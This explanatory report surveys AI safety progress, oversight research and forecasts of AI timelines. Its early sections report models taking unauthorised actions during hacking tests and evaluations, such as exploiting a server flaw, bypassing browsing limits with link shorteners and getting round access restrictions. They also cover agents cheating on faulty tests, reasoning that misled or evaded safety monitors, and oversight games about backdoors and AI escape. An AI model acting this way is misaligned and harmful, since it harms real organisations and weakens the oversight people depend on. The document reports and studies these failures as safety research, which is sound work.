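Tests don't catch every problem before a model reaches the real world. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of UK AISI's hacking tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) puts the total at 19 unauthorised actions, two by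 GPT-5.6 Sol and most of the rest by Mythos 5.

Milder problems also appeared outside hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required payment or special access
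- using link-shortening services to get past the limits of its browsing tool.

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the earlier hacking incidents. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

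These incidents prove that the behaviour occurs outside simulations, but they are poor evidence of a trend. Anthropic now searches its records more thoroughly and reports its findings more often, so the number of known incidents could rise even if its models behaved no worse.

### Better behaviour with weaker monitoring

Safety also depends on whether people can detect misbehaviour in time. GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect restrictions, but its written reasoning was harder to monitor, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. Astra could sometimes evade monitors under adversarial conditions.

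Anthropic found a related weakness when it tested its monitors on records of past incidents. One monitor that reviews a model's actions afterwards flagged only about 1% of what Mythos 5 did when it uploaded the malicious package, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

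A model that misbehaves half as often is not necessarily twice as safe, because its developers may also catch a smaller share of the failures. If failures fall from 100 to 50 but the share caught falls from 80% to 40%, the number missed rises from 20 to 30.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

A model that behaves well alone may behave badly in a group. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. Agents could report the fault, submit honest code that failed, or cheat, against their instructions, by writing code just to pass the faulty test. In 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, Vaid varied what the agents could see of one another's work.

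When agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the shared record marked as accepted, compared with 4% of agents who had seen only honest work. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated.

Vaid also planted one persistent cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds, but stayed at 12% when honest agents posted warnings. When these agents moved on to a second problem, none cheated.

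Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This shows that cheating under this kind of influence is not inevitable in a highly capable model. However, Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

The experiments compare working conditions instead of generations of models, so they don't show whether cheating is becoming more or less common. They do cast doubt on safety trends based on single agents, because a developer could cut the rate of cheating in agents that work alone and still see more cheating overall as customers move to large teams of agents.

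### Failures per task and total harm

Total harm can rise while models become safer per task. In a made-up example, the share of tasks that go dangerously wrong halves every year, but people give AI ten times as many tasks. Models also get more autonomy, so the average failure does twice as much damage as a year earlier.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million |
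| Failure rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Failures | 1,000 | 5,000 | 25,000 |
| Damage per failure | 1 unit | 2 units | 4 units |
| Total damage | 1,000 units | 10,000 units | 100,000 units |

Total damage still grows tenfold a year. To keep the damage constant, developers would have to cut the failure rate by a factor of 20 every year. Epoch AI estimates that token use is already growing about as fast as the growth in use assumed here.

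Even a tiny failure rate can matter when models are used at a large scale. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found four serious hacking incidents involving seven runs, or one run in about 69 million. But only 9.2 million records showed signs of internet access, and among those the rate was one in 1.3 million. In most of those runs the model probably had no reason to attack anything, so the rate could be far higher in situations where it does have a reason.

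Longer tasks make it harder to choose a fair measure of safety. Suppose an old model causes harm in 1% of one-hour tasks and a new model causes harm in 2% of ten-hour tasks. The new model causes harm twice as often per task but one-fifth as often per hour of work. If people use it for ten times as many hours as the old one, it will cause harm in twice as many tasks.

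## The size, methods and speed of safety research

The safety of new models depends partly on how quickly researchers find better ways to train and inspect them. Far fewer people work on safety research than on making models more capable, and their number seems to be growing more slowly. AI could speed up safety research as it has sped up capability research, but safety results are often harder to check. Developers could slow capability research to give safety research more time, and leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic argued for this in 2026.

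### People, papers and computing power

About 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022, by one count of organisations in the field. About 600 of them did technical research, such as testing models or studying their internals, and 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy. The technical workforce had grown exponentially since 2010, by 21% a year, doubling about every 3.6 years. Growth in the policy workforce was closer to linear.

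That count covers organisations known for safety work, so it misses many researchers in universities and in China who do similar work under other names. It also lists 10 technical staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where someone who works there estimated 18. It overcounts elsewhere, by including 25 people from a Cambridge research centre where perhaps only a quarter of the work concerns advanced AI, and by listing one organisation twice.

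Counting papers by subject gives a larger estimate of the field's size. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory found about 30,000 papers related to AI safety from 2017 to 2022, around 2% of all AI papers. The number published each year roughly quadrupled over that period, growing by about a third a year.

Capability research has probably grown faster than safety research. OpenAI had about 300 employees in 2021 and 3,000 in 2025, though many of them don't do research. The number of machine-learning papers has grown by about 41% a year, doubling about every two years. If the capability workforce grows by 35% a year and the safety workforce by 21%, the ratio of capability to safety workers doubles about every six years.

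Spending is harder to compare, because much safety research takes place inside AI companies. OpenAI uses an extra 20% of compute for safety monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, but monitoring models is different from researching better ways to monitor them. Anthropic wants developers to publish how they divide their compute and how well they oversee their agents, and has released a snapshot of its own figures.

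### Reading a model's internals

Interpretability researchers study the activity inside a model to try to work out what it computes. The main difficulty is that a single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things. In 2022, Anthropic researchers used small networks to show why. A network can represent more concepts than it has units if each concept has its own combination of units.

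A year later they found a way to separate these combinations, which they call features. They trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to describe a model's activity using only a few features at a time from a large dictionary. In a tiny language model, they broke down 512 units into more than 4,000 features, many of which matched something recognisable, such as legal text or DNA sequences. In May 2024, they extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. When they strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model began to describe itself as the bridge, which showed that the feature affected its behaviour.

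In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how features influence one another. When they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active and led to the answer, Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento.

Each of these results builds on the one before, but it is hard to say how fast the field is moving. The number of features rose about 8,000-fold in seven months, far faster than any measure of capability, mostly because the models and dictionaries were larger. People don't understand Claude 8,000 times better than they understood the tiny model. The tracing method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and a short prompt could take hours of human work.

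The usefulness of the features is also in doubt. In March 2025, a Google DeepMind team reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful requests, and gave work on them lower priority. However, Anthropic used interpretability later that year to investigate whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well only because it recognised that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to this recognition, the model misbehaved more often in some tests.

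By September 2026, researchers could still explain only small parts of a large model. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) compares the field to neuroscience, which can identify small mechanisms in a brain without fully explaining what the whole brain does. Pachocki hopes to train monitors that read a network's internal activity directly, which might catch misbehaviour even if no one fully understands the model.

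### Weaker models supervising stronger ones

If models become more capable than people, people may be unable to judge the models' work without help. Scalable oversight is the attempt to let weaker judges supervise stronger models. In debate, a method proposed in 2018, two models argue opposite sides of a question and a weaker judge decides which is right. In a 2024 experiment, debate raised human judges' accuracy from 60% to 88% on questions about a text they could not see. OpenAI tried a different approach in 2023, training GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2. On language tasks, the resulting model performed much better than the weaker model and almost as well as GPT-3.5.

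Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes as both the overseer and the model it oversees become more capable. They had models play games in which the overseer, called the Guard, tries to stop the other model, called the Houdini, from getting past it. They gave each model an Elo rating in each role and compared these with its general Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers.

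"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" predicts that a model's rating in a game stays flat until the model is capable enough to play, then rises linearly, and flattens again once it plays perfectly. Results in a simple counting game followed this pattern. The paper then uses four games closer to real oversight to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a model 400 points stronger than the original Guard, the model doing the overseeing.

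| Game | The Guard's task | What greater general ability does | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | find the killer hidden among the players | helps both sides, the Guards more | 13.5% |
| Debate | judge which debater is right | helps the judge but not the debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | spot a hidden flaw in a program | helps both sides, the attacker more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | keep an AI from escaping in a simulated story | helps the Guard but hardly helps the AI | 9.4% |

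A judge who guessed at random in Debate would be right half the time, so Debate's large lead over the other games is less impressive than it looks. In Backdoor Code, stronger attackers succeeded more often because more of their programs worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to spot.

These estimates allow for oversight in several steps, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. Suppose the target is 500 points above the first Guard in general ability and 300 points above it in the game, and each point of general ability adds one point in the game for both sides. A single step succeeds 15% of the time. With two steps, the gap at each step shrinks to 50 points and each step succeeds 43% of the time, so both succeed 18% of the time. With three, each step succeeds 55% of the time, and all three succeed 16% of the time.

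Oversight research has also built on earlier work. Engels and colleagues based their debate and backdoor games on experiments from 2024 and tested many more models. But they compared models of different strengths, not oversight methods from different years, so their results don't show how fast the methods are improving. They told the models to act as adversaries, and a model that tried to escape without being told to might behave differently. They also tested only single steps of oversight and calculated the results for several steps from those.

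Their paper also gives a formula that connects safety to the speed of development. If each new generation of AI has a probability p of escaping human control for good, and a new generation arrives every τ years, the chance of having kept control falls to one half after

t = τ × ln(½) / ln(1 − p)

If p is 10%, this takes 6.6 generations, which is 6.6 years at one generation a year or 1.6 years at one every three months. Slower development therefore lengthens this time even if oversight doesn't improve. The formula assumes p stays the same, but p might rise as models get stronger or fall if safety researchers use the extra time well.

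### Whether AI can speed up safety research

Some people hope that AI will speed up safety research, as it is starting to do for capability research. Agents could spend the hours needed to trace a model's reasoning, or run thousands of oversight games. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that some people expect self-improving AI to find new ways to keep AI aligned with human intentions and values. Pachocki wants to direct increasingly automated research towards this problem. OpenAI gives automated alignment research priority over making its models better at mathematics.

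Advances in safety have often come from advances in capability, which supports this hope. Pachocki's examples are reinforcement learning from human feedback, which made early assistants more useful and better behaved, and reasoning models, which made it possible to monitor a model's written reasoning.

There is little evidence from 2026 that automation has already sped up safety research. Pachocki says GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but he credits the improvement to advances that OpenAI had worked on for a long time. OpenAI's automated research intern still works under human direction, and the company aims to have a fully automated researcher by March 2028.

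There are good reasons to expect safety to benefit less than capability. According to Pachocki, current training methods improve easily measured skills faster than hard-to-measure ones. Measuring whether a program runs faster is easier than measuring whether a safety technique works, because the technique has to work in situations that nobody has tested, including those in which a model believes no one is watching. A model could also learn to do well on a safety measure without becoming safer.

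Some questions take time to answer however many researchers work on them. If half of a safety project's time is spent observing how a model behaves in real use, AI can at most double the project's speed, because the observation takes as long as before.

The essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* accepts that using weaker AIs to align smarter ones might work, but expects the result to be ambiguous. Developers would then have to decide whether to release a powerful model without knowing whether it was safe. Automated researchers could make this worse if people didn't trust them, because someone would have to check their safety research too.

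Some researchers doubt that safety research needs to go much faster. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a job in AI safety because current methods seemed likely to be enough, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British research agency, puts the risk of human extinction from AI at 5–8% even with no further progress in alignment, down from an earlier estimate of 40–50%. Transformer argues that some of the biggest problems remain far from solved.

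### Pachocki's warning

On 6 September 2026, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hopes that companies will often slow down voluntarily until there are shared minimum safety standards, which he wants auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce.

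His main worry is monitoring. OpenAI relies heavily on reading its models' chains of thought, the written steps they work through before answering. It tries not to reward or punish what a model writes there, so that training gives the model no direct reason to hide bad intentions. Pachocki says that this method is becoming less reliable, for several reasons:

- Reasoning increasingly mixes with messages to people, other AIs and tools, many of which OpenAI has to supervise.
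- Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning.
- Better pretraining lets models do more without writing out any reasoning at all.

For the last reason, the rapid fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss that Cotra and Denain measured is a safety problem as well as a sign of progress. Safety researchers may have to improve their methods just to monitor new models as well as they monitored old ones.

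Pachocki also argues for continuing quickly because people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend against dangerous AI. Kahn calls this circular, since the remedy for powerful AI is more powerful AI. The argument works only if the defensive models are safe enough to trust.

### Limits tied to safety milestones

Developers and governments can also choose the rate of progress, though most accounts treat it as the result of compute, ideas and bottlenecks. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) distinguishes a pause, which stops development, from pacing, which speeds it up or slows it down depending on how well society can cope. Leicht doesn't blindly support either, and complains that nobody has settled how pacing would work.

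In November, Pachocki proposed that companies agree on common limits, based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Companies would not cross a limit until people could understand and monitor AI well enough, for example because researchers had found a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Safety research would then help set the pace of capability research.

Kaplan welcomed the idea but objected to basing a limit on loss, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report. He argued that loss misses gains from reinforcement learning. A limit could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5, which scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, but allowed o3, which scored 149 despite its higher loss. He added that developers could change their training in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the model.

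Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

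In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) share some of these concerns but still support a limit on loss. They worry most about an overhang, meaning progress that companies have made but not yet used. If training methods become ten times as efficient each year, as Epoch AI guessed, a six-month limit would leave companies with an unused efficiency gain of about 3.2 times. Progress could then jump when the limit ended, or if a company broke it. Larsen and colleagues argue that even a temporary delay gains time, and they would prefer to restrict research on better pretraining methods too.

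Another option is to limit the compute that companies spend on improving capabilities. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a limit that would let companies use the rest of their compute for safety and other permitted work. Companies would have an incentive to relabel capability research as safety research, so the proposal would count doubtful cases as capability research. The two can be hard to separate. For example, human feedback improved both safety and capabilities.

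*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists principles for legislation that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, has proposed. One is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors. Such a limit would directly constrain the feedback loop that could make progress superexponential.

OpenAI's restrictions on itself give some idea of what a limit might do. In July 2026, the company found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused reinforcement learning on its newest deployment models for two weeks. If all progress had stopped for those two weeks, the length of tasks that AI can complete would have ended up less than 10% below its trend, assuming METR's doubling time of 3.6 months.

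In August, OpenAI moved Astra into more secure environments because the model might have had critical hacking abilities. The Next Web reports that the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% over the following week, but that about 85% of the freed compute went to other models. Their allocation rose by 17.2%. This implies that total use in the workloads OpenAI analysed fell by only about 2%. A limit on one class of models can therefore delay those models while the company shifts most of the freed compute to developing others.

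## What forecasters expected and what happened

How much time safety researchers have depends on how fast AI improves. Past forecasts of that speed can show how well linear, exponential and superexponential assumptions worked, because anyone who extends a trend has to assume a shape for it. They are a stricter test than curves fitted to past results, because the forecasters did not know the results in advance. Since early 2025, AI has beaten most forecasts of benchmark scores, while its effect on the wider economy has stayed about as small as most forecasters expected.

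### An early case for linear progress

The essay *AI is a Linear — Not Exponential — Technology*, which the International Institute for Analytics published around 2018, argues that an exponential technology would have "conquered the world" after 60 years of research. This doesn't follow, because a quantity that doubles every year for 20 years is still at about a thousandth of its final level after ten. The same objection applies to the essay's other main example, self-driving cars that had been "just around the corner" for thirty years, since software can improve exponentially for a long time before it is good enough to drive alone.

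The essay also gives practical reasons. Most organisations had too little data to train a system, language software needed a costly database of facts called a knowledge graph, and few people had the skills. Large language models avoided much of this difficulty, because one company trains a general model on a huge amount of text and thousands of others can use it. The essay also mentions that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, was at an early stage, which was at least as good a reason to expect faster progress later.

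The essay's predictions about business have been more accurate. In 2017, 76% of US executives in a Deloitte survey expected AI to transform their companies within three years. The essay argued in response that AI helps with tasks, not whole jobs, so companies would need many projects to see much difference. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, still found no large effects on GDP or employment in October.

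### Extending the trend in task length

The best model METR had tested by early 2025 had a 50% time horizon of 59 minutes. The first three rows of this table are different extrapolations to November 2026 from the data METR had then.

| Assumption | 50% time horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Linear, at the average gain since 2019 | 1.3 hours |
| Exponential, doubling every 212 days as since 2019 | 8 hours |
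| Exponential, doubling every 104 days as in 2024 | 68 hours |
| METR's actual estimate | up to 27 hours |

The linear forecast was too low by a factor of about 20, and the slower exponential was too low by a factor of 3.4. The faster exponential was too high by a factor of 2.5. The comparison is rough because METR used harder tasks for its new estimate, but that difference is very unlikely to explain an error as large as the linear forecast's.

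*Advice for a (young) investigator*, a 2025 talk at MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, used the seven-month doubling time to predict that a model would complete a full day's work with a 50% success rate by early 2027. Claude Opus 4.6 probably reached that level about a year early, though the estimate of its time horizon was very uncertain.

Some people overestimated how fast AI would progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalled seeing reasonable arguments that more reinforcement learning could bring eight-hour horizons by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours.

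### Greenblatt's forecast for 2026

By 2026, Greenblatt's expectations had proved too low. In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), Greenblatt estimates that in April, AI made engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic 1.6 times as fast but made overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because progress also depends on compute. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

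METR's later estimate for Anthropic implies a speed-up from AI of about 1.7 times. If that is right, AI's contribution was at least twice as large as Greenblatt expected. But the version that includes other developers' models implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times, the top of Greenblatt's range. Greenblatt had also expected Anthropic to benefit more than its rivals. The forecast was probably too low for Anthropic, but it may have been about right for the industry.

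Greenblatt had already revised his forecast once that spring. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he raised his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which AI takes over coding in early 2027 and the research feedback loop leads to superintelligence within the year. It is the best-known superexponential forecast and contains many numbers that people can check. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later.

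The AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. The best score on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified was 74.5% in mid-2025, below the predicted 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. The 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central forecast from the project's model, but at 0.66 times the pace shown on its published graph, which contained an error.

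The 65% figure depends on what one counts. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, and a plain average of all 15 gives 75%. The blog Second Thoughts objects that the score mostly reflects benchmarks and data centres, while AI research sped up only 17% as much as the scenario had predicted. That speed-up matters most for the later part of the scenario because it drives the feedback loop.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the overall score to between 70% and 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They had also dropped some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. They still counted some clear misses. China had not merged its AI projects as the scenario described, and American companies' security was worse than in the scenario.

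An outside count was more favourable. In April, the *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) listed 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track, and only four as behind. The other 22 were still emerging or too early to test.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues moved their dates later during 2025, then earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because METR's time horizons had grown faster than expected. A company with an automated coder would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. By August, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027. Lifland's was January 2030, with an 80% range from June 2027 to October 2070.

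A simple version of their method shows how sensitive such dates are to its assumptions. They assume that AI makes programmers u times as fast, and that the extra speed, u − 1, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put u at 2 and the doubling time at five months, and guessed that an automated coder would need a u of 20. The extra speed must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 21 months and gives a date of May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, closer to what Anthropic's staff surveys imply, the date is November 2027.

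METR's assessment of Anthropic then surprised Lifland, Halstead and colleagues. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they calculate that a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI is five months ahead of the scenario. Their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November, even with Kokotajlo's assumptions. They all now expect AI to replace human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

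Their fastest forecasts don't all depend on superexponential growth. A straight line through recent gains in "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments, reaches the required level between July and September 2027. An exponential curve through the speed-ups reported by Anthropic's staff reaches its own threshold in mid-2028. The linear forecast is earlier because it uses a different quantity and a different threshold.

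Forecasters at FutureSearch studied the team's models before publication and expected slower progress because of research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. A year later, they found many of the scenario's predictions "scarily close" to reality (FutureSearch, 2026).

### Panels and their benchmark forecasts

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly polls AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting world events). Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and later compared its forecasts with what happened.

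| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | about 3 hours (most panellists) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
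| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most panellists) | 5.7% |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while experts did somewhat better. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd found that advances they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

Forecasters made their largest error in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. AI solved one in September 2026.

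Todd gives two reasons for guessing too low. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster trend of 2024 would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can be as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. If a score starts at 2% and rises to 4% in six months, then three years after the start it will be at 14% if it keeps gaining two points every six months, but at 57% if the odds of success keep doubling.

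Some forecasts were too high. In another survey, people expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half. Forecasters still hadn't fully adjusted to the pace of progress by 2026. Cotra considered software forecasts from January "much too conservative" ten months before they were due. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores ten predictions of what AI would still be unable to do at the end of the year. One, that AI would be unable to play a game as hard as Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old, had already failed by August.

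### Opinion in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert on LEAP expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. Their medians for artificial general intelligence (AGI) were 2050 and 2047. The institute defines AGI as AI that can outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The gap of about 20 years suggests that panellists expect most of the wait for AGI to come after AI can complete such software tasks this reliably.

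Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, thinks AI research may not have to wait for that. Earlier in 2026, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He changed his forecast partly because of METR's result, the companies' figures on their own use of AI, and AI's results in mathematics. Patel argues that AI research rewards the same persistence and ability to combine known ideas as mathematics, because companies mainly care whether a new training method works. Ord objects that there is little evidence yet of AI asking powerful new questions, and Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability.

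A reader who used AI at work every day told Patel that it was far less capable than the essay claimed. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel largely agrees about ordinary office jobs, where today's models are limited because they can't learn as people do. But the forecast depends on AI automating AI research first and overcoming such limits afterwards.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that second step. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gives a 10% to 20% chance that within three years AI will sustain a software explosion on a roughly fixed supply of chips and real-world data. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040. In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, an earlier interview with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, one of them compared AI to horsepower in the Industrial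 Revolution, which also needed changes in farming, transport, law and finance.

Erdil and Kokotajlo made predictions for 2027 that will soon be testable. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the large online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

### Shared information and different questions

Forecasters read the same reports and one another's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) follows a group of public forecasters. Only Todd moved to an earlier date in 2025, but everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 did so. METR's November assessment then influenced both Patel and the AI 2027 team, so if METR is wrong about Anthropic, their forecasts share the error.

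The dates also refer to different events.

| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 team, November 2026 | AI replaces a company's human AI researchers | 2027 |
| AI 2027 team, November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI matches the best experts in every field | by 2030 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | full automation | median 2040 |
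| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | the institute's definition of AGI | median 2047, if before 2100 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | the institute's definition of AGI | median 2050, if before 2100 |

The AI 2027 team's dates are conditional on nobody deliberately slowing development. LEAP's are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely. Someone who held exactly the median views would therefore give AGI only a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, and an even chance some years later. LEAP polled its members in April and May, before AI's largest successes in mathematics and METR's assessment of Anthropic.

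Even the wording of a question can mislead. LEAP asked when most panellists would agree that AGI exists, so forecasters had to predict other people's opinions as well as technology. In an earlier round, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* was corrected after readers pointed out a mistake in how it presented a question of this kind.
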